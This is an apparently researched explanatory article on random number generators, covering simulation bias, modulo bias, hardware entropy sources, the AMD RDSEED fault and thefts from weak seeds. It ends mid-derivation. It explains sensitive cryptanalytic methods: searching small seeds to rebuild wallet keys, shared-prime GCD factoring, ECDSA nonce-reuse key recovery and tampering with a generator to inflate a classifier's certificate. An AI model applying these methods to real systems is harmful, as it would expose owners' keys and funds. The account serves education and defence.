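Murdoch (1993), in *Re: Nonrandom Random Numbers?*, summarised the results for a statistics newsgroup. The physicists made between 5 and 10 runs of ten million updates each. With the Wolff algorithm, which flips whole clusters of magnets at once, every generator except CONG gave a biased energy, a biased specific heat, or both. The errors were about one part in ten thousand, but they were 3 to 100 times the standard error, so anyone who trusted the error bars would have been confident in a wrong answer. CONG was within one standard error of the correct values. With the Metropolis algorithm, which updates one magnet at a time, CONG was off by more than 13 standard errors, while R250 and SWC did well.

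Others reproduced the failure. Coddington (1993), in *Analysis of Random Number Generators Using Monte Carlo Simulation*, found that R250, used with the Wolff algorithm, gave an energy off by 32 standard errors and a specific heat off by 70. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2008), in *Improving Random Number Generators in the Monte Carlo simulations*, measured an error of 0.00095, or 43 standard deviations, in an energy whose exact size is 1.45306. Coddington objected to calling the original five generators "good", because experts already knew of defects in some and nobody had published tests of others. But R250 had done well in earlier tests. Vattulainen, Kankaala and colleagues (1993), in *Hidden Errors in Simulations and the Quality of Pseudorandom Numbers*, ran extensive statistical, bit-level and visual tests on several generators, including two of the five, and found no sign of the bit correlations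 that Ferrenberg and colleagues had suspected.

Mertens and Bauke (2004), in *Entropy of pseudo-random-number generators*, explained what the tests had missed. The Wolff algorithm grows a cluster by drawing a random number for each candidate magnet and adding the magnet if the number is low enough. A cluster stops growing when it runs out of candidates, usually after more rejections than normal, so the last numbers drawn tend to be high even with a perfect generator. R250 later combines pairs of these numbers using XOR. If each has a 60% chance of starting with a 1, the result has only a 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% chance, because it starts with a 1 only when their first bits differ. The new number is then slightly too likely to be low, so the next cluster grows too large. A test that reads the output straight through misses this bias because it averages over all positions, not just those where a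 cluster has just ended. CONG did well here because it multiplies by a large constant, which scrambles the bias away.

However, linear congruential generators also give wrong results in some simulations. *Systematic errors due to linear congruential random-number generators with the Swendsen-Wang algorithm* reports simulations of the three-dimensional Ising model using a generator with a modulus of 2⁴⁸. Most grid sizes gave results close to a smooth curve, but a grid 128 magnets wide was off by 3% and one 256 wide by 21%, or about 170 standard deviations. A grid 192 wide was off by 0.2%. Both large errors were at powers of 2, where the generator's repeating low bits would be most likely to line up with the grid.

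Ferrenberg and colleagues concluded that physicists must test each algorithm together with the generator it will use, whatever tests the generator has passed. Such testing works when the right answer is already known. For problems without a known answer, Coddington recommended running the simulation with at least two very different generators and comparing the results.

### Bias from remainders

A program can also spoil good random numbers by the way it uses them. Suppose it draws a digit from 0 to 9 and has to choose among three options. A common shortcut is to divide by 3 and take the remainder:

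- 0, 3, 6 and 9 leave 0, so option A has a 40% chance;
- 1, 4 and 7 leave 1, so option B has a 30% chance;
- 2, 5 and 8 leave 2, so option C has a 30% chance.

Programmers call this modulo bias. Assigning the digits differently would not remove it, because ten digits cannot be divided into three equal groups. No test of the digits can detect the bias, since it arises only when they are converted into choices. A chi-square test on the choices could detect it, but would usually miss it with only 100 choices.

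The remedy is rejection sampling, in which the program ignores a 9 and draws again. The other nine digits are equally likely and divide evenly among the three options, so each option has a chance of exactly one third. This takes 1.11 draws on average.

With a 32-bit number instead of a digit, the bias among three options is negligible, but it grows with the number of options. If a program reduces a 32-bit number to one of 3 × 2³⁰ values (about 3.2 billion) by taking the remainder, each value in the lowest third is twice as likely as each value in the other two thirds, so half of all results fall in the lowest third.

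### Attacks on a robustness certificate

Many programs need random numbers that follow a bell curve, and the step that converts uniform bits into such numbers gives an attacker something to exploit. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, demonstrated this on randomised smoothing, a method of certifying that small changes to an image cannot change the label an image classifier gives it. The method adds bell-curve noise to thousands of copies of the image and lets the classifier vote. If the winning label gets at least a share p of the votes, the certificate covers every change up to the size

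R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.25, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.32, and 99% gives 0.58. Noise of the wrong shape can make the vote look more one-sided than it should be, which makes the radius too large.

Dahiya and colleagues altered PCG64, the default generator in NumPy. NumPy's conversion uses the lowest 8 bits of each 64-bit output to choose a slice of the bell curve, the next bit to choose the sign, and the other 55 to choose a position within the slice. Three attacks each changed one of these parts. The sign attack turned some negative numbers positive, the slice attack moved some numbers closer to zero, and the position attack pushed numbers away from zero. The researchers then certified 500 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, using 10,000 noisy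 copies of each.

The paper's headline figure, a radius inflated 81 times, is the largest ratio for any single image and came from the crudest attack, which made all the noise positive. Ratios can get this large when the true radius is close to zero. The two attacks hardest to detect reached maximum ratios of 18 and 6, and more than doubled the radius for only 5% and 4% of the images. The radius shrank for a substantial share of images. The position attack had little effect. Even a doubled radius is dangerous, though. Dahiya and colleagues cite earlier work on another image collection, in which an attacker who searched out to twice the certified radius had a 53% chance of finding a change that fooled the classifier.

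The paper's abstract states that NIST's tests fail to detect the attack, but the result depends on how much output is tested. With 1,000 streams of a million bits each, three of the 15 tests (the share of 1s, cumulative sums, and runs) detected every version of the attack. At least 980 of the 1,000 streams from the subtlest sign attack passed each of nine other tests. On shorter streams, pass rates for the first three tests fell sharply only above about 100,000 bits, although NIST recommends a minimum of 100 bits for these tests.

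The subtlest sign attack flips every fifth negative number, which changes about one bit in 640 from 1 to 0. A million bits then contain about 1,560 fewer 1s than expected, which is about three times the normal random variation of 500. In 100,000 bits, the shortfall is about 156 and the normal variation is 158, so the test of the share of 1s is unlikely to detect the attack.

Testing the finished noise helps, but the subtlest slice attack passed one such test, Shapiro–Wilk, on 5,000 samples with a p-value of 4.5%. The position attack was the easiest to detect in the raw bits and the hardest in the noise, so Dahiya and colleagues recommend testing both. The attacker needs access to the victim's generator, which is a strong assumption, although anyone who supplies the software or the cloud computer may have that access.

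### Why passing cannot show that a generator is unpredictable

Suppose someone encrypts 1, 2, 3 and so on with AES and publishes the key. The output passes every practical test that does not use the key, because failing one would reveal a weakness in the cipher. But anyone with the key can predict all of the output. The output is the same whether the key is secret or published, so testing the output alone cannot show which is the case. A tester who suspects a particular key can check it, but cannot check all 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

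The next-bit test sets a much higher standard than a test suite, because it requires every efficient program to fail at predicting the next bit, while a suite runs only a limited collection of programs. For example, Vigna says that his generator xoshiro256++ passes all the tests he knows of, but it is not cryptographically secure.

Physical sources can mislead a tester in the same way. *Quantum random numbers can pass the tests and still leak clues* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes guidance from the European standards body ETSI on monitoring quantum generators and protecting them from tampering, as well as testing them.

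*A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues, 2010), NIST's manual for the suite, warns that no set of tests can certify a generator for a particular use, and that testing is no substitute for trying to break the design. Many people still used the suite to certify generators. In April 2022, NIST decided to revise the manual and explicitly reject using the suite to assess cryptographic generators (NIST, 2022). As of February 2025, it had not started a draft. For physical sources, NIST plans to put more emphasis on stochastic models, which derive the probabilities of the output from how the device works.

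## Where do computers get physical randomness, and how has that supply failed?

A computer gets physical randomness by measuring small disturbances in its own circuits. The raw measurements are uneven and partly predictable, so the computer compresses them, mixes them with other inputs, and uses the result to seed a cryptographic generator. A fault at any of these stages can give programs predictable numbers that still look random.

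### From noise to bits

Heat keeps the electrons in a circuit moving, which makes the voltage fluctuate. One way to turn this noise into bits, a step called digitisation, is to amplify the voltage and record a 1 whenever it is above a threshold and a 0 otherwise.

Many chips instead use a ring oscillator, a loop with an odd number of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Because the number is odd, the loop can never settle, and its output keeps flipping. Electrical noise makes each flip slightly early or late, and this variation, called jitter, builds up over time. Suppose each cycle takes 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), give or take a random 2 picoseconds. After 10,000 cycles, the timing is uncertain by √10,000 × 2 = 200 picoseconds, or a fifth of a cycle. If a slower clock triggers a reading of the loop at that moment, the resulting bit is partly unpredictable.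 Reading the loop more often gives more bits per second but less uncertainty in each.

In *Getting Randomness Right*, McKay (2026) contrasts such purpose-built sources with "non-physical" ones, such as the timing of keystrokes, network packets or the processor's own work. Barker and colleagues consider purpose-built sources generally more reliable, because it is hard to measure how unpredictable people and networks are.

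### Correcting the bias

Raw bits are rarely even. If the voltage threshold is a quarter of a standard deviation too low, about 60% of the bits will be 1s, and the threshold can drift as the chip warms up or ages. Von Neumann's correction for a bent coin, which keeps the first bit of each unequal pair and discards equal pairs, also works here:

| Pair | Probability with 60% ones | Output |
|---|---|---|
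| 11 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | none |
| 00 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | none |
| 01 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% | 1 |

The method keeps 48% of the pairs, so 100 raw bits give 24 fair bits on average. The raw bits contained 97 bits of entropy, so the method wastes about three quarters of it.

The correction assumes that the bits are independent and that the bias stays the same within each pair. Suppose a circuit reads its noise so often that each bit repeats the previous one 90% of the time. The corrected output still has equal numbers of 0s and 1s, but its bits are not independent. After a pair such as 01, the last bit was 1 and is likely to repeat, so the next pair the method keeps is more likely to start with 1. Each output bit therefore differs from the one before it 64% of the time, which helps an opponent guess the next bit.

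For this reason, designers usually rely on a hash function, which mixes many raw bits together and can work even when the bits depend on one another, provided that their total min-entropy is high enough. Independent bits with 60% ones have −log₂ 0.6 ≈ 0.74 bits of min-entropy each, so 348 of them contain enough for a 256-bit seed, although designers collect more as a safety margin. Von Neumann's method would need about 1,070. NIST calls this step conditioning. Like any other formula, it adds no entropy and only packs the same uncertainty into fewer bits.

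### Health tests

Conditioning can also hide a failure of the noise source. If the source gets stuck and outputs only 0s, a hash that mixes in its own previous output will still produce a stream that looks random. NIST's *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (2018) therefore requires health tests on the raw data, before conditioning.

One of its two approved tests, the repetition count test, raises an alarm when the same value comes up C times in a row, where

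C = 1 + ⌈−log₂ α / H⌉

H is the min-entropy the designer expects from each sample, α is the acceptable rate of false alarms, and the brackets mean rounding up. With H = 2 bits and α = 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million), C is 11. The other, the adaptive proportion test, takes a sample and counts how often the same value appears in a window of 1,024 bits. For a source that should give a full bit of entropy per bit, the alarm goes off at 589 appearances. A source that had drifted to 60% ones would usually trigger it within a few windows.

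These tests detect only large failures. NIST gives the example of a source that should supply 8 bits of min-entropy per sample but has fallen to 4. With a cutoff of six repetitions, the repetition count test would need about a million samples to detect the failure. The source may keep releasing output in the meantime, so programs may already have used the bad bits. A lower cutoff would cause too many false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 2⁻²⁰ per sample, a source that produces a million samples a second would set off about one false alarm a second. At 2⁻⁴⁰, the other end of the range that NIST recommends, it would set off one about every 13 days.

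OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* describes an open chip design that runs four health tests on the raw noise, including the two from NIST, and then conditions the data with the hash function SHA-3.

### The operating system's pool

Most programs get their random numbers from the operating system, which combines several sources in an entropy pool. *Random number generator enhancements for Linux 5.17 and 5.18* (Donenfeld, 2022) describes how Linux does this. The system feeds the timing of hardware events, the processor's own random bits and other inputs into a hash function called BLAKE2s, then uses the hash to seed a generator based on the ChaCha20 cipher. This generator supplies all the programs on the computer. Linux reseeds it every few seconds soon after start-up, then gradually lengthens the interval to five minutes.

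Hashing the inputs together means that a bad one does little harm as long as the others supply enough entropy. Linux waits for 256 bits, but Donenfeld thinks that no one can estimate entropy robustly, so the system credits most events with either 1 bit or none. If a computer has too few events when it starts, Linux generates its own. It reads the processor's cycle counter, sets a timer, switches between tasks until the timer goes off, credits one bit, and repeats. The whole process, which Donenfeld calls "partially voodoo", takes about a second.

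Copying a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, also copies its pool of collected randomness. Two machines started from the same snapshot would produce the same random numbers. Linux 5.18 added a way for the host to notify each copy, so that the copy can mix in a unique value and reseed.

NIST's SP 800-90 standards divide up the chain as follows:

| Stage | Document |
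|---|---|
| Noise source, digitisation, health tests and conditioning | SP 800-90B (2018) |
| The cryptographic generator that stretches the seed | SP 800-90A (last revised in 2015) |
| How to connect sources and generators | SP 800-90C (2025) |

SP 800-90A originally approved four generators, but its 2015 revision dropped one of them, Dual_EC. By February 2026, NIST was working on another revision that would add a new design. SP 800-90C, which Barker and colleagues published in September 2025, sets out four ways to build a complete system. One covers the usual arrangement on a computer, where a hardware generator seeds the operating system's generator, which seeds those inside applications. Another adds fresh entropy to every output, so its security does not depend on a cipher.

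### Devices that made keys too early

In 2012, two groups of researchers found that many devices on the internet had made their secret keys before gathering enough entropy. Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012), in *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, scanned the whole public internet and collected keys from 12.8 million machines that used TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, and 10.2 million that used SSH, a protocol for remote login.

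Many of the keys were RSA keys. The public part of an RSA key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes p and q, and anyone who finds p and q can work out the private key. Nobody had publicly factored a well-made N of 1,024 bits. But if two keys share one prime, their greatest common divisor reveals it, and a computer can calculate that in about 15 microseconds. Take

N₁ = 11,413 and N₂ = 12,827

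Euclid's method replaces the larger number with the remainder after dividing it by the smaller, and repeats:

- 12,827 = 1 × 11,413 + 1,414
- 11,413 = 8 × 1,414 + 101
- 1,414 = 14 × 101 + 0

The last non-zero remainder, 101, divides both numbers. Dividing it out gives 11,413 = 101 × 113 and 12,827 = 101 × 127, so both keys are broken.

The researchers had 11 million different values of N, and checking every pair this way would have taken 30 years. They instead used a faster method by Daniel Bernstein, which took less than two hours. It multiplies all the values together once. Then, for each N, it finds the remainder when the product of the other values is divided by N, and takes the greatest common divisor of that remainder and N.

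Heninger and colleagues used the scans to obtain the private keys of 64,000 TLS machines (0.50%) and 108,000 SSH machines (1.06%). Nearly all the broken SSH keys were for a different system, DSA, and had leaked because the machines reused secret random numbers when signing. A further 5.57% of TLS machines shared a key with another machine in a way that looked unsafe, but most of these were using an unchanged manufacturer's default key. Only 0.34% of TLS machines had apparently generated identical keys because of bad random numbers.

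Almost all the affected machines were routers, firewalls and similar devices, which typically make their keys automatically on first boot. With no keyboard, mouse or disk to supply unpredictable events, two devices of the same model could start with identical pools and generate the same first prime. If a clock tick or other small difference then entered one pool, the second primes would differ. If nothing changed, the devices would make identical keys. Computing a greatest common divisor cannot factor identical keys, but the owner of either device would have the other's private key. The researchers reproduced the problem in Linux, whose generator at the time would supply numbers before it had any real entropy. They notified 54 manufacturers.

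The other group, led by Arjen Lenstra, found that about two in every thousand RSA keys in its collection offered no security. Lenstra and colleagues concluded that RSA was riskier than systems whose keys contain only one secret, because RSA needs two. Heninger replied on the same day, in CITP Blog's *New research*, that there was no need to panic. In their full paper, Heninger's group mainly blamed the devices' software. Their figures support this, because DSA keys have only one secret but failed much more often than RSA keys on the SSH machines. The damage to ordinary websites was small. According to *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era*, only two of the factored RSA numbers were in certificates that browsers would have trusted, and both certificates had expired.

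*Weak keys remain widespread in network devices*, a follow-up by Hastings, Fried and Heninger, examined how manufacturers and owners had responded to the warnings. The researchers factored about 313,000 of 81 million keys from scans made up to 2016. Many manufacturers seemed never to have released a fix, few owners had installed one, and some companies had started selling vulnerable devices after 2012.

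### The RDSEED fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors

Programs can reach the hardware generator in most PC processors through two instructions. RDRAND returns numbers from a cryptographic generator inside the chip. RDSEED returns values with fresh entropy, for seeding other generators. It can run out of values when programs call it too quickly, so the processor sets a status bit, the carry flag, to 1 if the value is good and to 0 if the program should try again.

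Price (2025), in *[PATCH] x86/amd* reported on 16 October 2025 that this signal was unreliable on AMD's Zen 5 processors. Price, a Meta engineer according to Linux Journal's *AMD Confirms Zen 5 RNG Flaw*, sent the report to the mailing list for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. More than 10% of the values that RDSEED marked as successful were 0, which it normally returns only when it fails. Price could reproduce this reliably by running two tasks on every processor core, one calling RDSEED constantly and the other using memory heavily, until about 90% of the memory was in use. In a separate stress test, RDSEED reported success only 3.5% of the time on one core and 0.3% of the time across many, so there were many failures that could be mislabeled.

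A working source of random 32-bit values returns 0 about once in 4.3 billion tries. If 10% of the values are 0, the min-entropy of each value falls from 32 bits to 3.3. A program that made 128-bit keys from four such values would produce an all-zero key once in 10,000 times, if the zeros were independent. Programs could have caught this quickly by running the repetition count test on the values they received, since for 32-bit values it raises an alarm at two identical values in a row. But they relied on the flag instead. Health tests on the raw noise would miss an error that the processor makes later, when it reports the result.

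H. Peter Anvin, another kernel developer, replied that RDSEED must never fail silently and that Linux should disable it widely until AMD knew the cause. Jason Donenfeld, who maintains Linux's generator, thought the kernel was safe. It used 768 bits of RDSEED output before supplying its first random numbers, so losing a tenth of them would leave about 690, well over twice what it needed even if RDSEED had been its only source. Donenfeld was more worried about RDRAND, which draws its seeds from the same source. If part of a seed were zeros, RDRAND's output would still look random, and nobody outside AMD could tell.

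Price (2025), in *[PATCH v2] x86/amd*, proposed disabling RDSEED on every Zen 5 chip. AMD's Borislav Petkov replied that, as far as he knew, RDRAND was unaffected and only the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of RDSEED were faulty. This meant 64-bit Linux kernels, which use the 64-bit form, had never been at risk.

AMD confirmed the fault in a bulletin on 23 October, rated its severity as high (7.2 out of 10), and soon added three workarounds:

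- use the 64-bit form;
- hide RDSEED from programs, so that they use another source;
- treat a 0 as a failure and try again.

Donenfeld questioned the last of these. Discarding genuine zeros removes less than a billionth of a bit of entropy per 32-bit value, but the method is safe only if the fault produces no wrong value other than 0.

On 28 October, Linux developers merged a version of the fix (Price, 2025, in *x86/CPU/AMD*) that hides RDSEED unless the processor has new enough microcode, the updatable instructions that control its inner workings. This stopped the desktop from starting for some users of CachyOS, a version of Linux with software built specifically for these processors. Its graphics library, Qt, checked for RDSEED at start-up and quit when it didn't find it. Qt used the 64-bit form, which was not faulty, but the processor has only one feature flag for all three forms, so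 Linux could not hide just the faulty ones.

AMD released new microcode for its main server chips on 28 October, firmware for most desktop chips on 25 November, and firmware for the remaining laptop and embedded models by 26 December. Owners then had to wait for their computer's manufacturer to pass on the firmware. In April 2026, Debian's *CVE-2025-62626* still listed the Linux distribution's microcode packages as vulnerable and pointed to the kernel workaround.

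AMD processors had failed in similar ways before. On some older ones, RDRAND returned only 1s after the computer woke from sleep, while still signalling success. The first Ryzen 3000 processors did this even without going to sleep, which stopped some versions of Linux from starting in 2019. In March 2025, Paulyshka (2025), in *[PATCH 0/2] x86/rdrand* reported that on an older AMD chip, RDRAND worked but RDSEED returned only 1s.

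### Quantum generators and certified randomness

A quantum generator measures events that, according to standard quantum theory, nothing determines in advance. In a simple design, single photons hit a half-silvered mirror, and the device records a 0 for each one that passes through and a 1 for each that bounces off. The detectors are never perfectly matched, so the bits still need conditioning. The buyer also has to trust the maker, because statistical tests cannot rule out a device that replays a stored list of random digits.

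Certified randomness aims to remove the need for that trust. One method uses a Bell test, which works like a game for two separate measuring stations. Each station receives a random bit, x or y, and must answer with a bit, a or b, before any signal could reach it from the other. They win if

a XOR b = x AND y

so their answers must match unless x and y are both 1. No plan fixed in advance can win in more than three of the four cases, or 75% of the time. Measurements on entangled particles, whose results are linked in a way that no such plan can imitate, can win up to about 85% of the time. A win rate reliably above 75% therefore shows that the answers were not all fixed beforehand, whoever built the equipment.

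In 2025, researchers at NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder reported a public service that produces random numbers from a Bell test on entangled photons. In its first 40 days, the service succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts and published 512 bits after each success, averaging about 1.1 bits a second. The certificate assumes that the stations cannot secretly communicate and that the equipment cannot predict x and y, but it sets no limit on an opponent's computing power. Because the bits are public, they suit lotteries and audits but not secret keys.

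Also in 2025, a team from JPMorgan Chase, the quantum computing company Quantinuum and several research institutions certified random bits from a single quantum computer over the internet. The team sent randomly chosen programs to a 56-qubit machine and gave it a few seconds to return a result from each. A quantum computer can produce a program's likely results simply by running it, but an ordinary computer would need much longer to find them. Quick answers that were likely enough on average therefore had to come largely from real quantum measurements, which are unpredictable. The team checked a sample of the answers on several supercomputers and certified 71,313 bits of entropy from about 30,000 programs, again roughly one bit per second of quantum computing time. The guarantee holds only against a restricted class of attackers, and a much faster way to simulate the programs on ordinary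 computers would undermine it. Both methods also need some initial randomness to choose the stations' inputs or the programs.

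## How have predictable numbers broken security systems?

With the start-up keys and the RDSEED fault, the computer supplied good randomness late or only in part. In most of the best-known break-ins, by contrast, the computer could have supplied good random numbers, but the program did not use them properly. Attackers worked out how the program chose its secret numbers, ran the same steps from every possible starting value, and kept the one that fitted, so they rarely had to break a cipher.

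### Seeds small enough to search

In 1995, Netscape's browser was the leading way to send a credit card number over the web. It encrypted each connection with a secret key from a pseudo-random generator, and Netscape would not explain how the generator got its seed. Two doctoral students at Berkeley, Goldberg and Wagner, worked out the method from the program's machine code. They explain in *Randomness and the Netscape Browser* that the Unix versions made the seed from the time in seconds, the microseconds, and two process numbers, which the operating system gives to running programs.

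An attacker with an account on the same computer could look up both process numbers with a standard command. The attacker could also record the network traffic to learn the time to the nearest second. Only the microseconds were then unknown, which left one million possible seeds. The browser also sent an unencrypted number, called the challenge, which it drew from the generator just before the secret key. The attacker could compute the challenge for each seed until one matched the number the browser had sent, then take the generator's next output as the key. Trying all million seeds took about 25 seconds on a workstation of the time.

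An attacker without an account had to guess at most 47 bits, although Netscape advertised 128-bit keys for the American version of its browser. The real number was lower because one of the process numbers was often 1, and an email to a non-existent user on the machine could bounce back with a recent process number in its header. Goldberg and Wagner thought a remote attacker could find the key in minutes. Netscape soon released a version with a better seed.

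Online poker had the same problem in 1999. A deck of 52 cards has 52! possible orders, or about 2²²⁶. ASF Software, which supplied several online card rooms, shuffled with a generator that had a 32-bit seed, so it could produce at most 2³², about 4.3 billion. ASF had published its shuffling code to show that its games were fair. Researchers at Reliable Software Technologies read the code and saw that the seed was the number of milliseconds since midnight, which has only 86.4 million possible values. By matching their clock to the server's, they cut the possible seeds to about 200,000.

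A player in Texas hold 'em sees two private cards and then three shared ones. Five known positions in the deck can hold 52 × 51 × 50 × 49 × 48 ≈ 312 million different sequences, so the five cards very probably matched only one of the 200,000 shuffles. The researchers' program found the matching shuffle during play and displayed every opponent's hand and the cards still to come.

In September 2006, a Debian developer accidentally created the smallest seed of all by removing some lines from the distribution's copy of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography package. A checking tool had warned that the lines used memory nobody had set to a known value, but one of them also mixed the real entropy into the generator. After the change, the only input that still varied was the process number, which had about 32,768 possible values. All machines with the same kind of processor then generated keys from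 the same short list, with one list for each type and size of key.

An attacker could make the lists in advance and try every key on a server. At ten login attempts a second, 32,768 attempts take 55 minutes. Luciano Bello, another Debian developer, found the fault, and Debian announced it in May 2008. Administrators around the world had to replace login keys and web certificates because the corrected package did not fix existing keys.

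### The Milk Sad wallets

A cryptocurrency wallet is essentially a private key, and anyone who has the key can spend the coins from anywhere. On 21 July 2023, an owner found a wallet empty despite having made its key on a laptop with no network connection and stored it in hardware wallets, small devices that sign payments without revealing the key. The coins had been taken nine days earlier, in the same minute that a friend with similar habits lost bitcoin. Both had made their keys with the same program, Libbitcoin Explorer, though several years apart.

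Some acquaintances who worked in security read the program's source code and found that version 3 made a 256-bit key as follows:

1. It took 32 bits from the system clock.
2. It used them to seed the Mersenne Twister.
3. It kept the top 8 bits of each of the first 32 outputs and joined them together.

A second command turned the key into 24 words, which owners write down as a backup. To test their reading of the code, the investigators ran the program twice, using a tool to make the clock show the same time, and the program printed the same 24 words both times. With the clock at zero, the list begins "milk sad wage cup", so the group named its project Milk Sad.

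The ease of predicting the Mersenne Twister from its outputs did not matter here, because the program kept those outputs secret. The program rejected any request for a key shorter than 128 bits, which a comment in the code gives as the minimum safe length, but its seed still had only 32. At a million seeds a second, trying them all takes

2³² / 1,000,000 = 4,295 seconds ≈ 72 minutes

At the same speed, a search through all 256-bit keys would take about 4 × 10⁶³ years.

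One home computer can't test a million seeds a second, because the standard method for turning the words into a wallet is deliberately slow. A summary by Milk Sad estimates that a gaming PC needs just under a day for the whole range, which is about 50,000 seeds a second, so twenty of them would reach a million. An attacker can search for all the wallets at once instead of choosing a victim, because Bitcoin's public ledger, the blockchain, lists every address that has ever received coins, and one pass through the seeds can compare each candidate with all of them.

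The main theft, on 12 July, took about 29.65 bitcoin, worth more than $850,000. Milk Sad estimates that thieves moved over $900,000 in total, including other currencies. The group found more than 2,600 weak Bitcoin wallets, but over 2,550 of them appeared to belong to a single automated user, and fewer than 50 looked like ordinary people's wallets.

Libbitcoin's developers denied that this was a bug. They thought the documentation made it clear enough that nobody should use the command for real wallets. The command's page warned that pseudo-random seeding "can introduce cryptographic weakness". Milk Sad argued that this was far too mild, and pointed out that the textbook *Mastering Bitcoin* recommended the command with no warning. According to the book, the command used the operating system's random number generator. A member of the Libbitcoin team had added that advice in 2015, the year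 before the project switched to the Mersenne Twister.

Like Libbitcoin, the Trust Wallet browser extension used a Mersenne Twister with a 32-bit seed, and thieves took about $170,000 from its users. Trust Wallet kept the lowest 8 bits of each output instead of the top 8, so the same seed gave a different key, and an attacker had to search for the two kinds of wallet separately. Trust Wallet disclosed its flaw in late April 2023. Suspected thefts from Libbitcoin wallets began on 3 May, though no one has shown that the disclosure led to them.

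### The LuBian bitcoin

A later post by Milk Sad reports that weak 256-bit keys made the same way had once protected far more money, tens of thousands of bitcoin. In August 2025, the blockchain analysis company Arkham reported that the Chinese mining pool LuBian, a group of computers that earned new bitcoin together, had lost 127,426 bitcoin in 2020, then worth about $3.5 billion, according to Finance Magnates.

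On 14 October 2025, the US Department of Justice asked a court to let it keep 127,271 bitcoin it already held. Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Seizes About $15 Billion in Bitcoin* (2025) calls this the largest forfeiture action in the department's history. Prosecutors also indicted Chen Zhi, founder of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Holding Group, over an investment scam.

Court filings document the seizure and the charges, and the blockchain records when coins moved. Anyone can check whether a key is weak by running the generator from every seed and comparing the resulting addresses with the ledger. The link between the seized coins and those taken from LuBian is less well documented. The news site ChainCatcher reports that addresses in the US indictment were among the hacked LuBian addresses, and that LuBian's keys came from a Mersenne Twister with a 32-bit seed. Another ChainCatcher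 article reports that someone emptied a large number of these wallets within hours on 28 December 2020.

The thief probably found the keys by searching the seeds, since the keys were easy to find that way and the wallets were emptied together. But the blockchain shows only that somebody signed with the right keys, and an insider, or an intruder who had copied LuBian's files, would have left the same record. The US government has not publicly explained how it got the keys. In November 2025, a Chinese government cybersecurity centre suggested that the United States had carried out the 2020 theft itself, which the blockchain can neither confirm nor rule out.

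The reported figures also differ. ChainCatcher puts the 2020 loss at 136,951 bitcoin, about 9,500 more than Arkham, and the number of weak wallets at 220,000. That number is close to the size of a cluster described in Milk Sad's *Update #13* (2025), but the cluster held only small sums, and the update does not connect it with LuBian. The cluster shows how easy it is to underestimate the number of weak keys. Milk Sad first checked only the first key from each seed and found 2,630 of these wallets. But the owner's software had often made 18 or more keys in a row from the same seed. Each key used 32 outputs, so the second began at output 33, the third at output 65, and so on. Searching at those positions raised the total to 227,294.

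People who lost money to the scams are struggling to claim any of the seized coins. One of their lawyers said in the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *Questions swirl around US plans for record $15B Prince Group crypto seizure* that a week of interviews with former scam workers had turned up little evidence linking his clients' losses to the bitcoin.

### The COLDCARD thefts of 2026

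COLDCARD is a hardware wallet from the Canadian company Coinkite. It contains a working hardware random number generator, but from March 2021 the software that made its keys used a different generator. The financial technology company Block traced the cause in *Predictable RNG Fallback and 32-Bit Reseed in COLDCARD Firmware*.

Coinkite had moved its key-making code to a new library, which got its random numbers by calling a function named rng_get. COLDCARD's firmware also included MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices, which has a function with the same name. Coinkite set a MicroPython option for random numbers to 0, expecting this to remove MicroPython's function, but it replaced the hardware version of the function with a simple pseudo-random generator. The library's safeguard checked only that the option had a value, so 0 passed and the software compiled without an error.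 The software then made keys from the simple generator, whose seed came from the chip's serial number and timers.

Newer models added randomness from two security chips. The software collected 40 bytes from them, hashed the bytes together, and then kept only 4 bytes of the result, or 32 bits. Block estimated how many candidates an attacker would have to try, assuming that the attacker knew the serial number and how many random numbers the device had already used:

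| Models | Attacker knows the timer values | Attacker does not know them |
|---|---|---|
| Mk2 and Mk3 | 1 | fewer than 2⁴⁰·⁷ |
| Mk4, Mk5 and Q | at most 2³² | fewer than 2⁷³·³ |

An attacker testing a million candidates a second would need about three weeks to try all 2⁴⁰·⁷. Block thinks the clock on the older models may always have started from the same value. That would leave only the 80,000 positions of a fast counter, which the same attacker could try in less than a tenth of a second. Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026) estimates 40 bits for the older models and 72 for the newer ones, close to Block's upper limits. Block warns against reading its upper limit for the newer models as 73 bits of security, because the timers depend on one another and an attacker may be able to narrow down their values.

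The thefts began at the end of July 2026, when thieves emptied 1,196 addresses in 41 minutes and took about 1,083 bitcoin, according to *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Three more waves brought the estimated total to 1,816 bitcoin, worth nearly $116 million. By November, the total was 1,778.84 bitcoin from over 8,600 addresses, according to CoinLab's *Coinkite Publishes Coldcard Postmortem* (2026). Coinkite does not consider keys at risk if their owners had mixed in at least 50 private dice rolls. Each roll of a fair die has log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of entropy, so 50 rolls supply 129 bits even if the device contributes no entropy.

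### Signatures that use the same number twice

ECDSA, the signature method that uses the NIST curves, needs a new secret number, called a nonce, for each signature. If a signer uses the same nonce for two different messages, anyone who sees both signatures can calculate the private key without searching.

The curve comes with a public starting point G and a public prime n. All the arithmetic below takes remainders after division by n, and "dividing" by a number means multiplying by whatever undoes multiplication by it. Let

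- d be the private key;
- z be the hash of the message, as a number;
- k be the nonce;
- r be the first coordinate of the point kG, which is G added to itself k times under the curve's addition rule.

The signature is the pair (r, s), where

s = (z + rd) / k

Two signatures with the same k have the same r, so the repetition is easy to spot. Their second parts are

s₁ = (z₁ + rd) / k and s₂ = (z₂ + rd) / k

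Subtracting one from the other removes the private key:

s₁ − s₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / k, so k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

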